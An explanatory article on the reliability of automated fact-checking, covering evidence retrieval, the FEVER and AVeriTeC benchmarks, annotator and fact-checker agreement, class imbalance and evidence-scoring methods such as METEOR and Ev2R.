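# The reliability of automated fact-checking: evidence retrieval, human judgement and benchmark scores

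## What an automated fact-checker does and how it is tested

Automated fact-checking uses software to find evidence about a factual claim and judge from it whether the claim is true. Researchers proposed it as an aid to professional fact-checkers, who can check only a small part of what circulates online. The software takes a claim, usually with its date and speaker, searches a collection of documents, and returns a verdict along with the passages it is based on. Much current research uses four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The fourth covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are true as worded but mislead by leaving something out.

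Researchers test an automated fact-checker by running it on claims that people have already checked and computing a score. A collection of checked claims with a fixed scoring rule is called a benchmark, and most evidence about the reliability of these systems comes from benchmarks.

### One claim, from query to justification

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition between fact-checking systems. Its worked example is the claim "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years," dated 2 November 2020 and attributed to Morgan Griffith, a US congressman. Human annotators had already divided the check into three questions and answered them. They asked for total US emissions in 2007 and found 7,371 million metric tons. They asked when emissions dropped and recorded the 2017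 total of 6,472.3 million. Finally, they asked whether emissions rose after 2017 and found an estimated 3.4% increase in 2018.

These three pairs are the reference evidence for the claim, and the annotators' verdict was conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The first two answers show a fall of about 12% over ten years, which favours the congressman, but the claim leaves out the 2018 rise. One could dispute the verdict, because a 3.4% rise reverses only part of a 12% fall, and the third answer concerns carbon dioxide while the other two cover all greenhouse gases. "Supported" would not be an absurd verdict, but a system that gives it is marked wrong.

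*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) presents a collection of claims and a simple system as a baseline for others to beat. The system's models are tiny by later standards, but its stages are easy to follow and most of them are still used in newer systems.

It begins by turning the claim into a search query. The baseline keeps only the verbs, nouns and adjectives, so the greenhouse claim becomes something like "USA succeeded reducing greenhouse emissions previous years". Nothing in that query points to an emissions table for 2007, so the baseline also searches with questions about the claim. A language model writes these, imitating the annotators' questions for the ten most similar claims in its training data. In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) report results for the same 20 claims searched in three ways.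 Searching with the claim alone found complete evidence for 6 of them, machine-written questions for 9, and the annotators' own questions for 16. The sample is small, but the wide gap suggests that much of the difficulty lies in knowing what to ask.

The next step is retrieval. The baseline sent its queries to Google, restricted the results to pages published before the claim, and kept the first 30. Paying for these searches was expensive, so the organisers of later competitions supplied a knowledge store, a fixed collection of documents gathered in advance for each claim, which systems can search instead of the live web.

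The documents contain far more text than is needed for a verdict, so the baseline ranks individual sentences by how well their words match the claim and keeps the top 100. It then generates a question that each sentence would answer, and a second model ranks the question-sentence pairs by relevance. The top three pairs are the retrieved evidence.

Next, the verdict model, a language model, reads the evidence and picks the label. In the baseline, it marks each pair separately as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, and a fixed rule then determines the label: support and refutation together give "conflicting evidence", support alone gives "supported", refutation alone gives "refuted", and anything else gives "not enough evidence". Judging each pair separately is a problem for the greenhouse claim, because a figure of 7,371 million tons in 2007 neither supports nor refutes anything without the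 figure for 2017. Newer systems give all the evidence to a large language model at once. Every team in the 2026 competition did so, according to Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*.

Finally, the system writes a short justification explaining how the evidence leads to the verdict. For the greenhouse claim, it would have to mention both the decline to 2017 and the rise afterwards. The 2024 competition did not include this step, but the 2026 competition restored it.

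An early mistake in this chain can be impossible to see in the final verdict. Suppose the search finds the 2007 and 2017 totals but misses the 2018 rise. A verdict model that reasons correctly from those two figures will return "supported", citing two accurate numbers and two good sources.

### How the search works

Keyword search in this field usually means BM25, a ranking formula that has been in use for decades. A passage scores higher the more often it contains the words of the query, and rare words count for more than common ones. A correction for length keeps long passages from scoring higher just because they contain more words. BM25 is fast and very good at finding exact names and figures. But it only matches words, so a sentence such as "national carbon output fell", which has no word in common with the greenhouse claim, would score zero.

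Embedding-based search, also called dense retrieval, deals with that problem. A language model trained to place texts of similar meaning close together converts the query and every passage into vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers. The search then returns the passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query's. This would probably find the sentence on carbon output. *Agentic Hybrid RAG for Evidence-Grounded Muon Collider Analysis* (2026), a physics paper on document search, notes that embeddings can blur fine distinctions and can do badly on rare acronyms and newly introduced terms. The difficulty with new terms is a problem for fact-checking because new claims often contain new names.

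Many systems therefore combine the two. A common way to merge the lists is reciprocal rank fusion. *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) gives the formula. In its unweighted form, each passage gets 1/(60 + rank) from each list, and the sums determine the final order. This favours passages that both searches rank fairly high. For example, a passage that comes third in both lists gets 2/63, or 0.0317, and goes ahead of one that comes first in one list and tenth in the other, which gets 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307.

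Reranking rescores a shortlist of retrieved passages. An embedding model compresses each passage into a vector without knowing the query. The usual reranker, a cross-encoder, takes the query and one passage together as a single input and scores the pair, as *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) explains. This tends to be more accurate, but each pair needs a new computation, so systems rerank only the best few hundred candidates.

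There is no standard method for retrieving evidence. Cao and colleagues report that the 2026 entries generally used keyword search followed by embeddings, but the team that won in 2025 used only embeddings, with the unmodified claim as the query.

### Precision, recall, correlation and agreement

Precision is the share of a system's results that are correct, and recall is the share of the results it should have found that it did find. If the reference evidence contains three facts about US emissions, and a system returns four facts, two of which are among those three, its precision is 2/4, or 50%, and its recall is 2/3, or 67%. Systems can raise one measure while lowering the other. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports a precision of 92% and a recall of 50% for one team, and 24% and 85% for another. The second team ranked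 higher because the scoring rule rewarded a complete set of evidence and did not deduct points for irrelevant additions.

Rank correlation is the standard way to check whether an automatic score follows human opinion. It measures how closely two ways of scoring agree on the order of things. The usual version, Spearman's, runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). If an automatic score ranks four systems A, B, C, D and human readers rank them B, A, C, D, the correlation is 0.8.

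Annotators who label the same claims will sometimes agree by chance, and the kappa statistic corrects for this. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the maximum possible value of that difference. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Its value depends on how chance is defined. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had 100 of their claims labelled a second time and reported a kappa of 0.619 using Randolph's version, which defines chance as picking evenly among the four verdicts. That implies the two labels matched on about 71 of the 100 claims. Fleiss's version instead estimates chance from how often the annotators used each verdict. Because most of the claims are refuted, two annotators guessing at those rates would often agree, so the same labels give a lower kappa of 0.503.

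### The benchmarks

Before 2018, the available collections were either small or lacked usable evidence. One from 2014 had 106 claims. Another, from 2017, had 12,800 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, but no evidence in a form that software could use.

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification; Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) was much larger than earlier fact-checking datasets. Annotators wrote its 185,445 claims by altering sentences from the introductions of Wikipedia articles. They negated a sentence, swapped one person or place for another, or made it more general or more specific. Other annotators, who did not know the original sentence, labelled each claim supported, refuted or not enough information. If they chose supported or refuted, they also marked the Wikipedia sentences that justified the label. The researchers checked this evidence against that of experts under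 no time pressure. They found that 95% of the sentences the annotators marked were correct (precision), but that the annotators had marked only 72% of the relevant sentences (recall).

FEVER also established the scoring principle that its successors kept. A verdict of supported or refuted earns a point only if the system also returns a complete set of reference evidence. The best of 23 teams in the first competition scored 64.21%. The test set was split equally among the three labels, and "not enough information" needed no evidence, so a program that gave that answer to every claim would have scored 33.33%, which is higher than eight of the teams scored.

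People wrote the claims in FEVER specifically for the dataset, and the wording can give away the label, so a system can score well without checking any evidence. *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) cites a 2019 finding by Schuster and colleagues that claims containing negation were labelled "refuted" so often that a system which saw only the claim did as well as one that used the evidence.

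AVeriTeC (Automated Verification of Textual Claims) was introduced in 2023 to address this problem. Its 4,568 claims come from the published work of 50 fact-checking organisations, and its evidence comes from the web, in question-and-answer form as in the greenhouse example. Evidence on the open web can be worded in many ways, so exact matching no longer works. Instead, an automatic score estimates how well the retrieved evidence matches the reference evidence, and a correct verdict counts only if that score is above a set threshold. The organisers call this conditional accuracy the AVeriTeC score. If a system gets 70 out of 100 verdicts right but clears the evidence threshold on only 50 of those 70, its conditional accuracy is 50%. The evidence condition is badly needed because fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look false. In the 2025 test set, 71.9% of the claims were refuted, so a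 program that always answered "refuted" would have been right that often without reading anything.

The winner of the 2024 competition scored 63%, against 11% for the baseline, and the 2025 winner scored 33.17%. The drop does not show that the technology got worse, because the two years' scores are not comparable. For 2025, the organisers switched to a different evidence score and newer claims. They also required every system to run on a single graphics processor, use openly available models and take a minute or less per claim.

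AVerImaTeC, released in 2025, extends the approach to claims that come with pictures, such as a genuine photograph with a false account of where it was taken. It has 1,297 claims, 352 of them for testing. Systems have to check the words and trace where the image came from, and the evidence may include images. In a 2026 competition using AVerImaTeC, the winning team scored 0.5455 and the baseline 0.1136.

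Researchers differ in how much they claim for such results. The team that won in 2025 wrote in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) that the previous year's competition had shown that checking real-world claims "can be automated to a significant extent". Schlichtkrull and colleagues, who created AVeriTeC, were more guarded about their own dataset. They wrote that its labels relate only to the evidence their annotators found, and that neither the data nor the models are meant for truth-telling. These positions are compatible, because a score is an average over claims that somebody has already checked, while someone using an automated fact-checker usually has a single claim that nobody has checked. This leaves open how much a high score should lead that person to trust the verdict.

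## How annotators produce the reference evidence and verdicts

A benchmark score measures how closely a system reproduces the evidence and verdicts that human annotators recorded, so it can be no more reliable than those records. For the original AVeriTeC dataset, Schlichtkrull and colleagues spent €40,835 on annotation, or about €9 per claim, and the company Appen supplied 25 annotators. The annotators worked from articles that professional fact-checkers had already published and rebuilt the reasoning in each one as questions and answers, so they did not need to be trained journalists.

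### The five phases

The researchers collected 8,000 fact-checking articles and removed 537 duplicates and 802 that were paywalled or no longer loaded. The rest went through three to five annotation phases, and no annotator saw the same claim twice.

In phase 1, an annotator finds the claim in the article and rewrites it so that it makes sense without the article. For example, "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" becomes a claim about Nigeria, because the speaker was a Nigerian presidential candidate. The annotator also records the date and speaker, and converts the fact-checker's verdict into one of the four AVeriTeC verdicts. Phase 1 also excludes predictions, opinions and claims that depend on analysing a picture or video.

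Annotators can change what is being checked when they rewrite a claim. If a claim is too vague to investigate, the annotator replaces it with the more specific version that the fact-checker looked into. In the guidelines' example, a complaint that Amazon is hurting towns, cities and states across the US might become a claim that these places are losing state tax revenue because of Amazon. The speaker never made this second claim, though it is much easier to check.

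In phase 2, a new annotator reads the article, including its verdict, and writes question-answer pairs that would lead a reader to a verdict without the article. The answers come from pages that the article links to or, failing that, from a search tool that is meant to return only pages older than the claim. Annotators may not cite the article itself or any other fact-check, although about 6% of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites. They then use the pairs to reach their own verdict, which may contradict the fact-checker's. An annotator who has not found enough evidence after ten minutes can stop and give a verdict, so some "not enough evidence" labels may be due more to the time limit than to a lack of evidence.

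Choosing between "refuted" and "not enough evidence" is partly a matter of judgement. Many fact-checkers rate a claim false when nothing supports it. AVeriTeC annotators should choose "not enough evidence" in such cases, unless evidence would almost certainly exist if the claim were true. By this rule, "Shakira is Canadian" is refuted, because much is known about her and none of it connects her to Canada. The claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence gets "not enough evidence", because records of an earlier curfew might not be online.

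In phase 3, another annotator sees only the claim, its metadata and the question-answer pairs. This annotator may not search the web or use anything beyond very basic knowledge. For example, the annotator may assume that Canada is a country, but not that it is the third-largest country. The annotator gives a verdict and writes a justification for it. If the verdict matches the one from phase 2, the claim goes into the dataset.

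If the two verdicts differ, phases 4 and 5 repeat phases 2 and 3 with new people, who can add questions or reword existing ones. After a second mismatch, the researchers discard the claim. The second round involved 28.1% of the training claims, 24.4% of the development claims, 25.1% of the original test claims and 20.0% of the test claims added in 2024.

The blind check in phase 3 is the best feature of this protocol, because earlier datasets often had labels that did not follow from their evidence. But the check only tests whether a second reader reaches the same verdict from the recorded evidence, so it cannot detect missing evidence. If the phase 2 annotator for the greenhouse claim had overlooked the 2018 rise and answered "supported", the phase 3 annotator would very likely have agreed, and the claim would have entered the benchmark with the wrong verdict and no recorded disagreement.

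### How far annotators agree

The organisers of the later competitions trained and tested candidates before hiring them. For the 2024 test set, according to Schlichtkrull and colleagues, candidates annotated ten practice examples for each phase, received feedback and annotated ten more. To qualify, they had to achieve an F1 score (a single number that combines precision and recall) above 70% for identifying the type of claim and the fact-checker's methods, produce at least two question-answer pairs per claim, and get more than 50% of verdicts correct. Of 34 candidates, 12 qualified. Akhtar and colleagues report that 8 of 9 qualified in 2025.

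The 50% requirement for verdicts is low. The practice claims in 2025 were a random sample of the 2024 test set, where 66.5% of claims are refuted, so a candidate who answered "refuted" every time would usually have met that requirement. The other requirements and the blind check on every claim probably do more to maintain quality.

The main evidence on agreement is the kappa of 0.619 from the second labelling of 100 claims in the original dataset. The second group of annotators repeated phase 2, so both groups had read the same fact-checking article and knew its verdict. The 100 claims also came from the finished dataset, after the researchers had discarded the claims on which annotators could not agree. The figure therefore measures how consistently people turn one article into one label. Two people who each checked the claim from scratch would probably agree less often.

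Annotators tend to agree less on evidence than on verdicts. *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2020) describes a dataset in which two annotators gave a verdict on each claim and marked which sentences in a fact-checking article justified it. Fleiss's kappa was 0.637 for the verdicts and 0.437 for the sentences, even though both annotators chose from the same article. Agreement was better on short articles, where there are fewer sentences to choose from.

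Experts also disagree with one another. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of news reporting by AI systems, expert evaluators who verified factual claims reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.39 (a chance-corrected measure of agreement, interpreted much like kappa). They disagreed partly about how strictly to read a sentence. One disputed claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A lenient reader would accept the claim because its main point is right, while a strict reader would reject it because of the word "all".

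*Decide less, communicate more* (2025) reports an even harder case, in which five medical experts judged the same five claims using the same research abstracts. Despite their expertise and the shared evidence, their agreement stayed low after several rounds of improvements to the task. For three of the claims, all five experts found no relevant abstracts. Five of the ten judgements on the other two claims were also "no relevant abstracts". Five claims are too few for a general estimate.

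### One annotation, two pictures of its reliability

The choice of statistic can make the same labels look reliable or unreliable. *From Articles to Premises* (Sahitaj, Kolanowski et al., 2026) presents PrimeFacts, a collection of evidence taken from 13,106 PolitiFact articles. A language model rewrote sentences from the articles to make sense on their own. Two annotators with a background in fact-checking then rated 100 of these sentences from 1 (incomplete) to 3 (complete). They gave the same rating 87% of the time, which looks high, but alpha was only 0.255, which most researchers would consider poor.

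The 87% agreement and the chance-corrected value of 0.28 are both correct. The annotators gave most sentences the top rating, and two people who do that will agree a lot whatever they are reading. Suppose each gives a 3 to 90 sentences out of 100 and a 2 to the other 10, picking at random. They will still match on about 82 sentences (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). The observed agreement of 87% is only 5 points higher, out of a possible 18, which gives the chance-corrected value of 0.28.

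The same two annotators also sorted the sentences by type of evidence (document, statistic, quote or context). They agreed on only 58% of them, but alpha was 0.441, clearly higher than for the completeness ratings, because annotators agree by chance much less often when several types are in regular use. The 87% raw agreement on completeness is enough to show that the rewritten sentences are mostly fine. Alpha is more useful for picking out the few bad ones, because the annotators largely disagreed about which those were.

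This applies to fact-checking benchmarks, where one verdict dominates. If two annotators agreed on 71% of the claims in the 2025 AVeriTeC test set, Randolph's kappa would be about 0.62, but Fleiss's kappa would be about 0.34.

### What the protocol does to the benchmark

The discard rule removes claims on which careful readers differ. This is sensible for building a test, since a label that two people cannot agree on is a bad basis for marking a system wrong, but it makes the benchmark easier than real fact-checking. Users will sometimes bring the kind of claim that the protocol discarded, and the benchmark score doesn't measure how the system will handle it. Claims with mixed evidence seem especially likely to fail the check twice. They made up 6.3% of the original test set and 1.7% of the 2025 one, though changes in what fact-checkers covered could also explain the drop.

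The protocol also makes one annotator's way of checking a claim the standard, even though there may be several. The dataset normally records the set of questions that one annotator wrote, guided by one article. One of the 100 claims that Schlichtkrull and colleagues had annotated again was about alcohol consumption in South Africa. One annotator might ask where the country ranked in Africa and find that it came ninth out of 53, while another might ask for average consumption per person and find 7.1 litres. Either could be a valid way to check the claim, but the two answers share almost no words.

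Across the 100 claims, the two sets of question-answer pairs averaged 0.22 on a word-matching score that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers recommended counting a system's evidence only if it scores at least 0.25, a threshold that a typical second human annotator would have missed. The score also cannot show why two sets of evidence match poorly. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that low scores between humans often came from different sources or wording, whereas their baseline system more often scored low because its evidence was wrong.

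The labels also depend on which claims fact-checkers choose to check. According to *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023), PolitiFact looks for statements that are verifiable, significant, possibly misleading and likely to spread, while FactCheck.org typically stops working on a claim once it appears to be true. A benchmark built from published fact-checks will therefore contain few true claims, and those will be ones that looked doubtful enough to investigate.

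### Mostly refuted claims, and what a constant guess would score

The resulting imbalance is large. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) draws on 214,646 claims that fact-checkers around the world reviewed between January 2019 and April 2024. The fact-checkers rated 76.3% false or misleading, 4.3% true and the rest somewhere in between. For AVeriTeC, Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried to reduce the imbalance by taking every claim marked true in their two-year window and only a random selection of the others. Refuted claims are still the majority in every part of the dataset, and their share has grown with each new test set.

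| AVeriTeC set | Claims | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (2023) | 3,068 | 27.6% | 56.8% | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Development (2023) | 500 | 24.4% | 61.0% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| Test (2023) | 1,000 | 25.5% | 62.0% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Test (2024) | 1,215 | 17.3% | 66.5% | 4.1% | 12.1% |
| Test (2025) | 1,000 | 22.2% | 71.9% | 1.7% | 4.2% |

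A system with a plain verdict accuracy of 75% on the 2025 claims scores only about three points higher than always guessing "refuted". On the AVerImaTeC test set, where about 78% of claims are refuted, the same 75% would be worse than always guessing "refuted".

Conditional accuracy does not fully solve this, because a system can search well without judging the evidence. A system that always answered "refuted" would match the 2025 winner's 33.17% if it cleared the evidence threshold on 46% of the claims, at the same rate for every verdict. Nothing suggests that the winner worked like this, but the score alone is not enough to rule it out.

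Macro-F1 shows the weakness of always guessing the most common verdict more clearly than accuracy does. It averages the F1 scores for each verdict, giving rare verdicts the same weight as common ones. On the 2025 test set, always answering "refuted" would score 0.84 for that verdict and 0 for the other three, for a macro-F1 of 0.21. The same kind of baseline, calculated by Sahitaj and colleagues for their PolitiFact claims, scored 0.39 with two verdicts and 0.10 with five. Their best results with language models that read the extracted evidence were 0.81 and 0.42. Benchmarks that report only overall accuracy hide this difference, along with many systems' poor results on rare verdicts.

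The claims that ordinary people wonder about seem to be much more evenly split between true and false. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied posts on X that users had asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, to fact-check. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them to be true. This is a rough estimate because Grok makes mistakes, but a second AI system agreed with about four in five of its verdicts in a sample.

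A difference like that changes how often the same system is right. A system that correctly labels 90% of refuted claims and 60% of supported ones would be right 83% of the time with the proportions of refuted and supported claims in the 2025 test set, but only 75% of the time with equal numbers of each. The additional errors would all be true claims that it fails to label as supported.

### Whether fact-checking organisations agree with each other

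AVeriTeC's annotators start from a professional fact-checker's article, so any inconsistency among fact-checkers can carry over into the labels. This inconsistency is hard to measure because two organisations rarely check the same claim. Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025), in *FACTors*, gathered 118,112 English-language fact-checks from 39 organisations and used software to match the claims. Only 2,977 of the 113,762 distinct claims, or 2.6%, were checked by more than one organisation. The matching is imperfect, but most labels taken from fact-checks clearly rest on one organisation's work.

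Several studies of the overlapping claims found fairly low agreement. According to Altuncu and colleagues, the political scientist Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that they agreed on 49 of the 77 fact-checks they had in common, or 64%. The abstract of an earlier working paper, which Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) reproduces, gives a kappa of 0.52. Altuncu and colleagues also cite a study of five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 presidential election, which found agreement on 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks, or 68%. Wack and Warren cite a lower figure from a 2026 study by Renault and colleagues, in which three hired professional fact-checkers rated the same 188 posts and agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

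Other studies found almost perfect agreement. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* compared verdicts by FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Fact Checker on claims in campaign advertisements. Agreement was 98–100% in 2008 and 95–100% in 2012, depending on which organisations had checked the claim. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, matched 749 claims checked by Snopes with claims checked by PolitiFact and found one real contradiction.

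Much of the gap comes from what each study counts as disagreement. Before any adjustment, Lee and colleagues found identical ratings for only 69.6% of the claims, which is close to the supposedly low findings. They then checked the 228 mismatches by hand. In 98 cases, the two organisations used different rating scales; Snopes, for instance, has labels such as "scam" and "satire" that PolitiFact lacks. In 59, the organisations focused on different aspects of the same claim. For example, both found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact chose "mostly false" over "false" because members' office budgets had gone up. Another 57 pairs were similar claims that differed in a key fact.

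These explanations are reasonable, but the adjustment could only raise agreement. Lee and colleagues looked for false mismatches among the disagreements and did not report a similar search for false matches among the 521 agreements. The mismatches over focus also matter more for a benchmark than for a newspaper reader, who learns from either article that the pay rise did not happen. A benchmark keeps only one label, and a "mostly false" rating that depends on a point of context could become either "refuted" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

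Markowitz and colleagues found the same split between the basic verdict and the finer rating when they compared how PolitiFact and the Washington Post rated statements Donald Trump made during his first term. The two agreed almost completely on whether a statement was false or misleading, but only moderately on how bad it was. The main comparison made agreement on the first point more likely, because the Post's database held only statements it had already judged false or misleading, and the researchers compared them with PolitiFact ratings of "half true" or worse.

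Agreement also depends on the difficulty of the claims. According to the abstract of Lim's published study, on the Social Science Research Council's website, the two organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the range of "half true" and "mostly false". A benchmark's "refuted" labels are therefore probably quite dependable when the claim is plainly false, as many are. A different newsroom would be most likely to change the labels for half-truths and selective use of facts.

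## How retrieved evidence is scored automatically

The reference evidence for a claim usually shows how one annotator checked it, so the designers of an evidence score have to decide when different evidence found by a system counts as a match. Since 2018, fact-checking competitions have first required systems to find the same sentences as the reference evidence, then evidence with similar wording, and most recently evidence that states the same facts. Conditional accuracy counts a correct verdict only when the evidence is sufficient, so a more lenient matching rule can give the same system a much higher score.

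### Exact match: the FEVER score

FEVER requires a system to retrieve every sentence in at least one of the evidence sets that annotators recorded for the claim. For example, checking a claim about an actor and a film may take one sentence from each of their Wikipedia pages. A system that finds only the sentence from the actor's page gets no point, even if its verdict is right.

*A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) divides the task into finding the right documents, finding the right sentences in them and judging the claim. A system earns a point for a claim only if it gets all three right. If it succeeded at each step 80% of the time, independently of the other steps, it would earn the point for about 51% of claims.

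Anyone can recompute an exact-matching score and get the same result. But a good sentence gets no credit if the annotators did not mark it, and FEVER's annotators had marked only 72% of the relevant sentences. For the first competition, Thorne and colleagues had people annotate the additional evidence that systems returned and used the results to extend the reference evidence. Organisers would have to repeat this work for every new system. On the open web, exact matching would accept only the page that the annotator happened to use.

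### Word overlap: Hungarian METEOR

For AVeriTeC, Schlichtkrull and colleagues replaced exact matching with METEOR, a score from 0 to 1 developed to evaluate machine translation. METEOR counts the words that two texts share, including synonyms and different forms of the same word, and gives a lower score if the shared words come in a different order.

A claim has several reference question-answer pairs, and a system returns several pairs of its own, so the scoring program has to decide which to compare. It uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning items one to one, to find the matching with the highest total. The evidence score is then:

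evidence score = (highest total METEOR score from a one-to-one matching) / (number of reference pairs)

If exact matching replaces METEOR, this formula gives the share of reference evidence that a system found, as in FEVER. In the 2024 competition, a correct verdict counted only if the evidence score was at least 0.25, and only a system's first ten pairs were considered.

The score is divided by the number of reference pairs, so systems lose points for returning too few. A system that returns one pair for a claim with three reference pairs cannot score above 0.33, even if it copies a reference pair word for word. The top six teams in 2024 all submitted more than nine pairs per claim on average. The threshold of 0.25 was also harder to reach for claims with more reference pairs. Averaged over all teams, the evidence score was 0.31 for claims with one reference pair, 0.26 for claims with two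 and 0.20 for claims with three or more.

Several teams noticed that they could raise their scores slightly by submitting the same evidence more than once. Suppose a system returns one long passage about US emissions and two irrelevant pairs. METEOR gives the passage 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 against the three reference pairs, and gives each irrelevant pair 0.02 against every reference pair. The best matching uses the passage only once, so the score is (0.40 + 0.02 + 0.02)/3, or 0.15, which fails. If the system submits the passage three times instead, the algorithm can match a copy to each reference pair. The score becomes (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20)/3, or 0.30, which passes, although the system has found no new evidence.

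Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested this on the 2024 baseline by adding two copies of each question. The baseline's evidence score rose by 2 points and its conditional accuracy by half a point. These gains are too small to explain the large gaps between teams, but they show that the score can rise without better evidence.

Contradictory evidence is a more serious problem for word overlap. In one case from the 2024 competition, a system's evidence directly contradicted the reference evidence by giving different numbers, but it scored highly because the wording was similar. A single figure often decides the verdict in fact-checking, but METEOR counts a wrong figure as one mismatched word among many. In another case, the evidence led to the same conclusion as the reference evidence and human raters gave it full marks, but it scored poorly because its length and wording were different.

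### Comparing facts: Ev2R

Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, proposed using a language model to compare what the two sets of evidence state. This scoring model splits both sets into separate facts. It then checks whether the reference evidence supports each retrieved fact, and whether the retrieved evidence supports each reference fact. Its instructions forbid it to use outside knowledge. The results give two familiar measures:

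precision = retrieved facts that the reference evidence supports / all retrieved facts

recall = reference facts that the retrieved evidence supports / all reference facts

The method combines these into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The other half of Ev2R comes from a classifier, a smaller language model trained to predict verdicts. It reads the claim and the retrieved evidence and gives each possible verdict a probability. The score uses the probability of the reference verdict, on the reasoning that good evidence should lead to the right verdict even if it differs from what the annotator found. The two halves have equal weight:

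Ev2R = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × probability of the reference verdict

For the greenhouse claim, suppose the scoring model treats each of the three reference answers as one fact: the 2007 total, the 2017 total, and the 2018 rise after three years of decline. A system retrieves the article about the 2018 rise and a statement about climate policy that is not in the reference evidence. The article mentions both a decline and a rise, so the system correctly answers "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.40. If the classifier gives the reference verdict a probability of 0.70, the Ev2R score is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 0.55.

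The score depends on how the scoring model divides the text into "facts", which are usually whole sentences. For example, Akhtar and colleagues count as a single fact a sentence that says onions may have some health benefits but there is no evidence they cure colds. A model that split this sentence in two would count two facts instead of one and might produce a different score.

The classifier is meant to help when a system finds valid evidence that differs from the reference. The *Ev2R* paper discusses a claim that Nigeria is the fifth-largest recipient of money sent home by its diaspora. The reference evidence ranks Nigeria seventh, while a system found a source that ranks it sixth. Both sources refute the claim, but neither supports the other, so the fact comparison gives a low score. A good classifier would still label the claim as refuted by the retrieved evidence. However, models of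 this type sometimes rely on superficial cues such as shared words, so a classifier can reach the correct verdict without properly assessing the evidence.

### Why the competitions kept only recall

The 2025 and 2026 competitions used recall alone rather than the combined score. Akhtar and colleagues, who organised the 2025 competition, said they did not want to penalise systems for adding evidence that the annotators had not found necessary, such as background context. The original AVeriTeC evaluation left out precision for much the same reason.

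This is a sensible reason to drop precision. In the greenhouse example, the statement about climate policy halves the system's precision, although it might be useful to a reader. But scoring only recall rewards systems for submitting more evidence, so the organisers kept the limit of ten items. In 2026, Cao and colleagues also limited each item to 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words). A system can still submit 15,000 tokens, or roughly 11,000 English words, for one claim and get full marks if they include the three facts that matter.

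Dropping the classifier created a problem that the organisers' explanation does not address. They justified the move away from METEOR with the two answers about alcohol consumption in South Africa, which are both valid but share almost no words. Neither answer supports the other, though, so Ev2R recall would also be low. The new score accounts for different wordings of the same fact, but a different and equally valid fact still does not raise it.

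### What happens when the evidence is altered

To test Ev2R, Akhtar and colleagues automatically altered evidence from the AVeriTeC test set and measured how much each score changed. The score should have fallen when an alteration damaged the evidence and stayed the same when it left the meaning intact. They used GPT-4o as the scoring model for the precision and recall figures.

| Alteration | Score should | METEOR | Ev2R precision | Ev2R recall |
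|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a large part of the evidence | fall | −30.6% | −21.2% | −59.5% |
| Shuffling the text at random | fall | −32.3% | −6.8% | −6.0% |
| Writing numbers as words | stay the same | −8.3% | +0.1% | 0% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | stay the same | −8.2% | −11.6% | −11.3% |
| Adding redundant sentences | stay the same | −26.2% | 0% | −0.1% |
| Adding noise | stay the same | −31.8% | −28.7% | −2.2% |

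Recall does best overall. It fell the most when evidence was missing, and by less than 4% in eight of the nine tests that preserved the meaning. The exception was the synonym test, where METEOR did slightly better. The noise test also supports the decision to drop precision, which fell by 28.7% when irrelevant text was added. Redundant sentences lowered METEOR here, whereas duplicates raised the 2024 scores, presumably because the sentences made one text longer while the duplicates were separate pairs.

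Recall fell by only 6% in the shuffling test, so evidence that a person would struggle to read could still pass. The classifier results are hard to interpret because the average fall in the tests that preserved the meaning was about 4% for Ev2R's classifier component but about 40% for a classifier tested on its own, although both use the same type of model.

None of these tests changed a fact, such as an emissions figure, so they do not cover METEOR's worst failure. A separate experiment comes closer, using VitaminC, a collection that pairs claims with two nearly identical passages, one supporting the claim and the other refuting it. The researchers checked whether a high score meant that two pieces of evidence led to the same verdict. The rank correlation was 0.03 for METEOR, which is practically no relation, and 0.23 for Ev2R's recall with GPT-4o, which is better but still weak.

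### How the threshold changes the score

In the greenhouse example, the system has the right verdict and a recall of 0.33. The 2025 rule required recall above 0.5, so the system would get no credit. The 2026 threshold was 0.3, so the same answer would count as correct.

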